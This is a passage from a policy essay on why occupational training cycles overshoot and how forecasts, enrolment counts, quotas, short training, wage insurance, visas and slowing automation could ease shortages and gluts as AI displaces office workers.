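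Forecasts of a shortage of people with doctorates, which the NSF and others made at about the same time, failed too. The National Research Council found that many people who had gone to graduate school expecting a good job market were badly disappointed. The forecasters had not foreseen a recession, the end of the Cold War, or the effect of a law that let professors work past the old retirement age. Their models also left out rising pay, immigration and scientists who change fields, all of which help to close a shortage. The forecasts failed mainly because of these errors, not because they drew in enough students to prevent the shortage. They may have drawn in some, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

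Forecasters may also have a stake in what they predict. Howard Wolpe, who chaired the subcommittee, blamed the error partly on the former NSF director's ambitions for a larger education budget. In 2000 the National Research Council recommended that the NSF avoid any conflict of interest by no longer producing official forecasts, and concentrate on collecting data and publishing them promptly. It thought students mainly needed a rough idea of their likely careers and of the job market a few years ahead.

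### Radiology after 2016

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists immediately because AI would soon replace them. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 and demand for them is growing fast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

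The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice about training. The distinction matters because AI did become very good at reading some kinds of image. The US regulator has approved hundreds of AI models for medical imaging, according to Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists' services?*, yet hospitals are widely short of radiologists. The number of scans keeps rising as the population ages, and training programmes have not kept pace. Even an accurate forecast of what software can do would not have shown how many radiologists hospitals wanted.

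The advice would have been harmful if hospitals had followed it. Suppose 4% of radiologists leave each year, specialist training takes five years, and hospitals had accepted no trainees from 2016 to 2020. The workforce would not have started shrinking until 2021, because earlier trainees would still have been qualifying. By 2025 it would have been about 18% smaller, and anyone starting training then would have needed another five years to qualify.

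Radiology may still be at risk over the next decade. AI is far more capable than it was in 2016, and someone who starts medical school in 2027 would finish training as a radiologist in about 2036.

### Why numbers in training matter more than wages

Wages reflect the job market for people who have already qualified. A new student will compete mostly with people who are still in training, and colleges can count them.

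The cobweb model gives a measure of what the count is worth. A student who knows the size of every class now in training can work out how large the workforce will be in the year before she qualifies. If she bases her choice on the wage that this workforce implies, and not on today's, the equation becomes:

*x*(*t* + *k*) = (1 − *d* − *d* · *e* · *b*) · *x*(*t* + *k* − 1)

As before, *x* is the gap between the workforce and its long-run level, *k* the training lag, *d* the exit rate, *e* the entry response and *b* the wage response. Each year's gap is now a fixed fraction of the previous year's, so students no longer react to a shortage that earlier classes are about to fill. The table applies this to the earlier example of an occupation with four years of training that is suddenly 20,000 workers short, with *d* at 5% and *e* at 6. All figures are in thousands.

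| Year | Starting training: students see only today's wage | Starting training: students also see numbers in training | Workforce: only today's wage | Workforce: also numbers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 6.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 93.6 | 91.6 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 111.0 | 98.5 |
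| 17 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 |

Students who know how many people are in the classes ahead of them begin to hold back from enrolling in year 1, and no surplus follows. With these figures, the workforce would overshoot only if *e* × *b* exceeded 19. When students see only the wage, the threshold is 1.7, and Freeman's estimates put *e* × *b* between 1 and 3.

The count has to be recent. If students see it a year late, the occupation behaves as if training took two years, and overshoot begins at an *e* × *b* of 4.5. If they see it two years late, the threshold drops to about 2.5, which is within Freeman's range. The National Student Clearinghouse's early estimates are rough, but they may be more useful to a student than exact figures that arrive two years later.

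Even if only a third of students used the count and the rest looked at the wage alone, the largest surplus in the example would be about 5%, compared with 11% if nobody used the count.

Students also need to know roughly how many workers employers will want. Ten thousand people in training would be far too many for petroleum engineering but would barely affect nursing, so the most useful figure is probably the number of people due to qualify each year per expected opening. That ratio would not have helped petroleum students in 2013, because the forecast of openings was far too high.

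### What students do with better information

Trials that gave students information about jobs have mostly changed their beliefs more than their choices. In a Finnish trial, Kerr, Pekkarinen and colleagues told about 5,000 final-year students in 97 randomly chosen high schools what graduates of particular programmes earned and how easily they found work (*Post-Secondary Education and Information on Labor Market Prospects*, 2020). A third of the students said they had changed their beliefs, according to the 2015 version of the paper. The students most likely to change their beliefs began applying to programmes that led to higher pay, but there were too few of them to produce a significant average effect on applications or enrolment.

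American results are similar. Ruder and Van Noy (2017), in *Labor Market Expectations and Major Choice for Low-Income, First-Generation College Students*, showed college students what graduates earned. The students then expected to earn less, but mostly in subjects they had not chosen. Campus Technology's *Study* (2018) reports that the information did not change their choice of subject, although students without it had overestimated their earnings, particularly in business, science and engineering. Another large American experiment also found no effect, whether researchers told students about pay, job satisfaction or how closely graduates' jobs matched their subjects. Its participants' plans were not settled, since 46% of first-year students changed subject before they graduated.

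These results give little reason to expect that a website will prevent crowding. Students may care more about liking a subject than about a difference in average pay, or they may already know roughly which degrees pay well. But none of these trials told students how many others were in training, which is harder to find out than average pay and changes faster. The Finnish trial also suggests that information works best on people who know little to begin with. That may include a 30-year-old secretary choosing between nursing and electrical work, who has perhaps not talked to a careers adviser for a decade.

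A randomised trial due to finish in December 2026 may provide stronger evidence. *Labor-Market Information and College Major Intentions* (2026) surveys undergraduates about what they expect from the job market and tests whether information about it changes the subjects they intend to study. It has no published results yet.

### Capped places

A quota limits how many people may start training each year. According to Moullan and Chojnicki's *Is there a 'pig cycle' in the labour supply of doctors?* (2017), governments regulate the number of medical school places in all the rich OECD countries. France, Belgium and Germany base the number on predicted need, while in Australia, Britain and the United States budgets for training places set the limit. Governments limit places to control spending, keep standards high and avoid a surplus of doctors. Moullan and Chojnicki add that the limits protect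 the pay and job security of existing doctors.

As in American nursing, a surge in applications cannot cause a glut, but planners can cause one by adding too many places. An official who adds places when doctors are scarce and cuts them when doctors seem plentiful makes the same mistake as a student who judges by today's wage, because doctors take seven to ten years to train. OECD (2015) slides show that the quota for French medical students rose and fell repeatedly between 1971 and 2013.

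Moullan and Chojnicki looked for this cycle in 17 countries between 1991 and 2004. A 10% rise in their measure of shortage was followed by a rise of about 7% in the share of new graduates among doctors five to seven years later. In the model's terms that is an *e* × *b* of about 0.7, which is too weak to cause an overshoot by itself. The countries also moved between shortage and surplus every few years, much faster than a cycle driven by medical training could. The link between shortages and later graduates was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for influence in both directions. There is better evidence that planners respond late than that their responses cause the swings.

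OECD (2015) notes that most planning models for doctors and nurses assume, for convenience, that present numbers are about right. If a country already has 10% too few nurses, such a model will build that shortage into its targets.

Some quotas have little effect on admissions. Australia's nursing admissions rose by 40% in the four years before it abolished its cap on nursing students in 2009, and by 25% in the four years after. The OECD attributes the slower growth to a lack of training capacity and suitable applicants.

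### American doctors: from surplus to shortage

In 1976 the US government asked an advisory committee whether the country was training too many doctors. In 1981, according to the National Academies, the committee forecast a surplus of 70,000 doctors in 1990 and 145,000 in 2000. It recommended that no new medical schools open and that existing ones admit fewer students. A critic writing for the Cato Institute pointed out at the time that many people had believed in a doctor shortage about fifteen years earlier.

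Medical schools largely followed the advice, although it was voluntary. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Planning of U.S. Physician Shortages*, only three new schools granting the standard medical degree opened between 1980 and 2005, and the number of students entering such schools fell from 16,600 in 1981 to 15,800 in 1989. In 1997 the government froze its direct funding for residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors complete their training. Residency directors who expected a surplus had already shrunk their programmes, according to Health Capital Consultants' *Provider Supply Series*.

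Forecasters disagreed widely about the size of the surplus. California Healthline's *Physician Surplus* gives estimates from the 1990s including 31,000, 73,000, 80,000 and 165,000 doctors. In December 2003 the American Medical Association dropped its position that there was a surplus, but it did not declare a general shortage, according to American Medical News (2004). In 2005 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) called for medical schools to take 10% more students, and a year later it called for 30% more.

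Green, Dodoo and colleagues (2004) found in *The Physician Workforce of the United States* that three forecasts of the number of doctors, including the 1981 one, came within 5% of the actual figure for 2000. The error was in estimating demand. The Niskanen Center argues that people want more health care as they grow richer, which the committee had not allowed for.

The number of doctors in the United States kept growing despite the freeze on medical schools, and in the decade to 2004 it grew twice as fast as the population. Foreign-trained doctors filled more than twice as many residency posts in 2000 as in 1980, and osteopathic schools, which award a different medical degree, kept expanding. The freeze therefore did less damage than its critics sometimes imply, though the country still has fewer doctors per person than most rich countries.

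Forecasts of the present shortage vary as much as the old forecasts of surplus. *The National Physician Shortage* compares HRSA's forecast of a shortage of 187,130 doctors in 2037 with the AAMC's forecast of a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 in 2036. The AAMC, whose members train doctors, used its figures to argue for more investment in training. It forecast a smaller shortage than it had previously, but assumed that the number of residency posts would keep growing, according to OR Manager's *Updated physician shortage projections smaller but still significant* (2024). Without more funding, the shortage would be much larger. This is a more honest way to forecast, because readers can see which response is assumed. Green and colleagues had advised family doctors to avoid "over-reacting to the workforce study of the day".

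### What a quota costs

Suppose a profession takes eight years to enter, 3% of its members leave each year, *e* × *b* is 3, and a jump in demand leaves employers 20% short. With free entry, the model produces a surplus that peaks at about 4% more than twenty years after the jump, then shrinks. A correct quota would prevent that surplus. But if officials set the quota 10% too low and kept it there for 25 years, the workforce would end up about 5% too small, and pay would be 3% to 5% higher if *b* is between 0.5 and 1. In this example, an ordinary planning mistake does about as much harm as the surplus the quota was meant to prevent.

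Training too many people and training too few hurt different groups. In a glut, the newest graduates lose most, and low pay soon deters others from entering. When a quota is too tight, patients pay more or wait longer and rejected applicants lose a career, while existing members of the profession gain. Those members are organised, and governments ask them for advice. In 1997 the American Medical Association, the Association of American Medical Colleges and other medical bodies jointly declared that the United States was heading for a surplus of doctors. They may have sincerely believed it, but they had less reason than patients to look for the error.

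Quotas make the most sense where training is expensive for taxpayers and useless outside one occupation, and where an independent body can revise them often. Electricians and nursing assistants meet none of these conditions well. A cap on apprenticeships would also add little, because contractors already take on fewer apprentices when work is scarce.

### When forecasts of AI change every few months

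Forecasts of AI's abilities now change much faster than any of these tools can respond. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, publishes updates about every three months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

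A student who began a four-year degree in September 2026 will see about fifteen more of these updates before she graduates. They concern AI research and programming, not nursing or wiring, and radiology shows why a forecast of AI's abilities should not be treated as a forecast of jobs. Still, forecasts updated this often are very different from the population figures that help officials predict how many teachers a country needs.

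A single official forecast of jobs in 2035 is therefore likely to be badly out of date before the people who relied on it qualify. Conditional forecasts would stay useful for longer. Officials could estimate how many nurses hospitals will need if AI takes over most paperwork and how many if it doesn't, and students could follow the news to see which case was coming true. In 2000, the National Research Council recommended collecting data for forecasts of this kind.

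Enrolment counts stay accurate when AI forecasts change. Suppose 1,200 people a year are due to qualify for an occupation that will have 500, 1,000 or 1,500 openings a year, depending on how AI affects it. A student can't tell which, but she can see that there will be enough jobs in only one of the three cases. If she knew only that pay was high, she might think the occupation was safe in all three.

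Quotas are the slowest tool, because a change in medical school places in 2027 would first affect the number of doctors between 2034 and 2037. Officials also can't predict AI's effect on medicine any better than students can. If officials guess wrong, they impose the same mistake on every applicant, whereas students who disagree will at least choose different occupations. Officials could instead limit how fast places grow, to perhaps 10% a year, so that a few months of alarming news about office work could not double a class. At that rate a class would take just over seven years to double, and in a real shortage patients would have to wait.

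## Reducing the cost of a wrong choice: shorter training, income support and migration

Some people will choose the wrong occupation even with good forecasts and enrolment data. Governments can reduce the harm by shortening training or supporting people's incomes while they switch occupations. They can also bring in workers from abroad when an occupation is short of them, or try to spread displacement over more years.

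### Shorter training

Halving a four-year training lag can remove most of a glut. It raises the value of *e* × *b* at which overshoot begins from 1.7 to 4.5, which is above Freeman's range. The table repeats the example of an occupation that is suddenly 20,000 workers short, with the same very strong entry response (*e* = 6, *b* = 1), and changes only the length of training.

| Year | Workforce with four-year training (thousands) | Workforce with two-year training (thousands) |
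|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 100.5 |
| 9 | 111.0 | 100.2 |
| 17 | 94.4 | 100.0 |

With two-year training, the shortage is nearly over by year 4, and the largest surplus is about 500 workers instead of 11,000.

Colleges can divide nursing training into steps that each lead to a job, even though they can't teach a four-year degree in two years. The secretary could train for about a year as a licensed practical nurse, work as one, and then decide whether to train as a registered nurse. The whole route may take longer than a degree, but each decision commits her for only a year or two. If registered nurses' pay has fallen by then, she can stop and still have a licence, whereas a student who leaves a degree halfway usually has no qualification.

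Credit for past experience also shortens training. Federal apprenticeship standards let sponsors count earlier work towards the required hours, so a builder's helper with credit for 2,000 of 8,000 hours can qualify in three years instead of four. A secretary has no such hours to count, and even a medical secretary, who knows a hospital's vocabulary and routines, has done no supervised clinical work.

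A licence that is valid in several states could let a surplus of workers in one place relieve a shortage in another. The Nurse Licensure Compact, an agreement among more than 40 states, gives nurses such a licence. DePasquale and Stange (2016), in *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, followed 1.8 million nurses and other health workers as states joined at different times, and found no increase in nurses' labour supply or mobility, even in counties that border another member state. Nurses probably stay where they are more because of homes, spouses and schools than because of licensing paperwork.

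Short courses can raise pay considerably. *Career Technical Education and Labor Market Outcomes* (Stevens, Kurlaender and Grosz, 2019) compared Californian community college students' earnings before and after vocational certificates and degrees. Average gains ranged from 14% to 45%, with the largest in health programmes and gains of 15% to 23% in other fields. But far fewer people had reason to leave office work then, and the gains that Hyman found among workers displaced by trade faded in states where training was short.

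Training also fails when it doesn't match the jobs on offer. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of trainees in the trade adjustment programme found work in the occupation they had trained for. Sector programmes try to avoid this by choosing an industry with vacancies and building the course around what its employers want. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-paid Americans in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* The programmes raised earnings by more than a tenth, and in some cases by about a third, mostly by moving trainees into better-paid industries and occupations.

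Those trials are the strongest evidence for any kind of short training, but they are an imperfect guide to the next few years. The programmes admitted only applicants who were likely to finish, so a programme open to every displaced clerk would probably do worse. Also, one of the most successful, Per Scholas in New York, trained people for computer support, which is now exposed to AI. Employers know what they need this year, but they may be no better than students at predicting what they will need in five years.

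Several American efforts in 2026 rely on short or employer-led training. Since July 2026, under a 2025 law, federal Pell Grants for low-income students have covered courses of eight to 15 weeks, provided that at least 70% of students finish and 70% find jobs. The job test is based on past results, so a course could pass because last year's graduates found work, even as its intake triples. ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) describes a proposal, backed by Congressman Sam Liccardo, that would give companies tax credits for training and hiring and expand partnerships between employers and colleges.

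Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US, a non-profit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It plans pilots with employers and officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and hopes that Congress will copy what works. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so companies that sell AI are helping to pay for it.

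Short training costs little per person, but training a large group is expensive. The $500 million that RAISE US started with would pay for federal training vouchers for only about 3% of the 6.1 million most vulnerable workers. Short training is least helpful to people who fail the screening and those whose chosen job requires thousands of supervised hours.

### Wage insurance, paid training and longer benefits

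Someone who loses a job at 52 may never recover the cost of a long course. Wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs, may suit them better. From 2009, American workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign competition could claim half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Payments were capped at $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000. A clerk whose pay fell from $48,000 to $38,000 would receive $5,000 a year.

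Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, measured the effects of this offer using records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared otherwise similar workers on either side of their 50th birthday. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the economists made the same comparison among workers whose petitions for trade assistance the government had denied, and subtracted the result.

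Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, although the gap disappeared after four. Over those four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, which is about a quarter more than the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. They earned more because they returned to work sooner. Their first spell without a job was about three months shorter, and there was no sign that they settled for worse jobs.

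The younger workers in this comparison could still use the rest of the trade programme, so the result suggests that paid training with wage insurance helps people of about 50 more than paid training alone. This may not hold for a 30-year-old, who has decades to recover the cost of a course.

Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance did not encourage people to move into growing industries, although its supporters had hoped it would, since most displaced workers changed industry whether or not they were eligible. This is reassuring about crowding, because the payments helped people return to work without sending more of them into the same few industries.

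Wage insurance could still add to crowding in jobs that are easy to enter. If the clerk who used to earn $48,000 becomes a nursing assistant on $42,260, she receives a top-up of $2,870. If crowding then cuts nursing assistants' pay by 10%, her top-up rises to about $4,980. Because the insurance covers half of the pay cut, she has less reason to look elsewhere than an uninsured worker. But nursing assistants train in weeks, so a long overshoot is unlikely.

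Paid training gives people a much stronger incentive to enter a crowded occupation. In the earlier payback example, crowding doubled the time that a two-year course took to pay off, to about ten years. If the government paid the fees and half of the $38,000 wage that the trainee gave up, she would recover her remaining cost in a little over four years, even with crowding. The subsidy would more than offset the deterrent effect of the glut. An agency could reduce this problem by paying less for courses in occupations where many people are already training, and by publishing the numbers it uses.

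Longer unemployment benefits affect crowding least when they have no training requirement. They give people time to look for a suitable job, and people can spend that time waiting or retraining.

Severance pay also leaves workers with a reason to avoid crowded occupations. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, notes that many countries require employers to pay it on a fixed schedule. A worker with a fixed payment bears the whole of any fall in pay in her next occupation.

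### The American proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have introduced a series of bills on AI and job loss, many of them focused on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The most detailed on income is a draft that Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released on 23 October 2026. It would set new minimum standards for unemployment benefit, provide a jobseeker's allowance that includes gig workers, and pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

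States now set their own limits on unemployment benefits. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks, starting by January 2028. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%, and that workers who retrain could get up to 26 more weeks. It also cites a report of income support for up to two years and a pilot scheme to help with tuition.

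For a clerk earning $38,000, 26 weeks of income support at half pay is worth $9,500, less than a quarter of what a year of full-time study costs her in fees and lost wages. That would support a short certificate but not a nursing degree. Two years of support would make longer courses possible, but it would also attract more people to occupations with a long training lag.

The 8.5% unemployment threshold for longer benefits is poorly suited to job losses concentrated in a few occupations. If all 6.1 million of the most vulnerable workers lost their jobs and none found another, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 3.6 percentage points, in a labour force of roughly 170 million. The longer benefits would not begin unless unemployment was already near 5%.

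The Democrats had no Senate majority when they published the draft, and Blake thinks it is unlikely to pass. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Hill reports that the think tank Third Way has also proposed federal wage insurance for workers whom AI forces into lower-paid jobs. Litan (2026) likewise offers a costed plan for workers whom AI displaces, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

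Hyman and colleagues calculate that wage insurance paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less unemployment benefit. Recipients claimed an average of about $5,600, so a million recipients would cost $5.6 billion before any savings. The savings might shrink in a large scheme. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new benefit claims were eligible for the American programme, too few to affect other job seekers or the wages that employers offered. If a large share of displaced workers had the same incentive to return to work quickly, some would take jobs that others would have got.

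Most of these schemes help people who have lost a job. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that many freelancers and gig workers don't pay into social insurance and can't expect to receive it. Young people who were never hired have no previous wage to insure, although they account for most of the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The jobseeker's allowance in Wyden's draft might reach some of them.

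### Work visas

Employers can hire an engineer from abroad much faster than a college can train one. The National Academy of Engineering argues that, since Congress increased the number of skilled temporary visas in 1990, the supply of engineers has been able to adjust within about a year, the time it takes to apply for the annual allocation. Pay would then rise less in a shortage and attract fewer students, so cycles would be shorter and milder.

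The effect of visas on the cycle depends on whether the migrants stay after the shortage ends. Suppose that, in the example with four-year training and an *e* of 6, visas fill a quarter of the remaining shortage each year. After three years, employers are 9% short of workers instead of 20%. But the students who enrolled in those years still qualify, and the surplus peaks at nearly 10%, compared with 11% without visas. About 11,000 of the migrants would still be working in the occupation, more than the entire surplus, so in this example visas prevent the glut only if the migrants leave when it begins. In that case, the migrants bear much of the cost of the cycle.

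Another objection is that visas hold down the wages that would have attracted residents. Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) tested this with a model of the computing boom in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists in the United States*. They estimate that if firms had been unable to employ more foreign computer scientists than in 1994, pay in 2004 would have been 2.8% to 3.8% higher and 7.0% to 13.6% more Americans would have worked in the occupation, but its total employment would have been 3.8% to 9.0% lower. In these simulations, visas increased the workforce by less than the number of migrants and slightly lowered pay. The results depend on how easily Americans could have moved into computing from other fields.

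Estimates for nursing are less favourable. Cortés and Pan (2014), in *Foreign Nurse Importation and the Supply of Native Nurses*, compared American cities that received different numbers of foreign nurses. Over ten years, each arriving foreign nurse was associated with one to two fewer native nurses working in the city. In states that relied more on foreign nurses, fewer natives took the licensing exam when more foreign nurses came. Part of the local effect could come from native nurses moving to other cities, which would not reduce the national supply. Where nursing schools are full, losing some applicants would only shorten the queue, so the effect on the number of new nurses today may be smaller.

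Visas cost governments little. The main costs fall on resident workers, through lower pay, and on the countries that trained the migrants. Visas also leave out many shelter occupations. The main skilled visa, the H-1B, is for jobs that normally require a degree, so contractors can't use it to hire electricians. Congress allows private employers 85,000 new H-1Bs a year. Most foreign nurses come on permanent visas, which can take years to get, so the supply of nurses can't adjust within a year as the supply of engineers might.

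### Training places in a slump

A government could pay employers to keep taking apprentices when construction slows. In the United States, contractors and unions registered about 160,000 fewer apprentices from 2009 to 2011 than they would have at the 2004 rate. Subsidizing half of a first-year electrician's pay, about $15,800 at today's wages, for each missing apprentice would have cost some $2.5 billion.

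The actual cost would have been larger, because officials can't tell which apprentices employers would have hired anyway. Subsidizing every new apprentice in those three years would have cost about $6.6 billion. Officials could spend less by subsidizing only apprentices hired beyond a firm's recent average, but then firms struggling to maintain their intake would get nothing.

There are cheaper ways to keep existing apprentices in training. A programme could schedule their classes during the slump, when 576 hours would fill about 14 weeks of full-time study. Employers could also use *short-time compensation*, which lets them cut everyone's hours while unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. Wyden's draft includes a section on it. Apprentices on shorter hours keep their places, though they earn less and qualify later.

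Supporting training through a slump works only if demand returns. Subsidised places would have helped the building trades after 2009 but would have worsened the glut of petroleum engineers after 2014, so officials would have to judge whether demand was likely to recover. Measures that protect existing apprentices would also not help people who had yet to find a sponsor.

### Slowing displacement itself

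Pay falls less if office workers arrive gradually. Suppose 10,000 extra people enter an occupation with 100,000 workers, four-year training, a 5% exit rate, an *e* of 3 and a *b* of 1. If they all start training in one year, the surplus peaks at 10% and pay falls by 10%. If they start evenly over five years, the surplus peaks at 8.7%, and over ten years it peaks at 5.5%. When they arrive more slowly, other students have time to see the lower pay and choose something else, and existing workers have time to retire.

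Brakes are one of the four groups of policies for AI's effects on work in Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). One argument for braking, from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), is that competing firms may automate faster than is good even for their own profits. Laid-off workers spend less, so every firm in the market sells less. The firm that lays them off keeps all the savings on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

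One of their examples has seven identical firms. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income elsewhere and spend half of any wages on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35, of which the firm that automated it loses $5 and its rivals lose $30 between them. Tasks also get harder to automate, and the extra cost rises steadily from zero for the first task to $100 for the last.

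Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, the point at which the extra cost reaches $65. If the firms could agree on a common rate, they would choose 35%. Each would then earn about $6.10 more per task than if nobody automated, compared with only $1.60 more at 65%. No firm gains by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales when the others laid people off. More competitors make the problem worse, since each one bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopoly would bear them all and automate only 35%.

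The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $30 here. A tax on profits wouldn't help, because it takes the same share of profit whatever a firm decides. A universal basic income wouldn't help either, because it raises sales by the same amount however many tasks firms automate.

Retraining and wage insurance help by replacing more of the lost income. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their income instead of 30%, the best common automation rate would rise to 50%, while firms would automate 67% of tasks. The gap between the two rates would be much smaller, but firms would automate slightly more than before. In this model, better support therefore makes layoffs less harmful without slowing them, so it would not reduce the number of people looking for a new occupation.

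The size of the effect depends on how much workers spend on what their own industry sells. If insurance clerks spent a more realistic 2% of their wages on insurance, rather than half, firms would still automate about 70% of tasks, but the best common rate would be only about one percentage point lower. Lost spending matters more across the whole economy, where central banks and governments can try to replace it. In the model, firms automate too slowly if displaced workers find better-paid jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely, since displaced workers have usually lost earnings for years. Their argument shows how firms could automate too fast, but it doesn't establish that they are doing so.

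The taxes now before Congress differ from the kind the model recommends. Wyden's separate proposal would tax data centre operators to fund help for workers. It might slow automation a little by making AI slightly more expensive, but it would also tax computing that displaces nobody. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), a collection of statements by the bill's supporters, describes a tax on large technology companies that would fund job training, paid work that carries a credential, and a stronger safety net. Whether this tax would also slow layoffs depends on whether the amount a company owes rises with the number of tasks it automates.

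A tax on automated tasks would be hard to collect, because firms often automate part of a job and reorganise the rest. Customers would wait longer for cheaper services, and untaxed foreign firms could undercut domestic ones. The tax would give office workers more time to change occupations, but it would do little for young people if firms responded by keeping their present staff and hiring nobody new.
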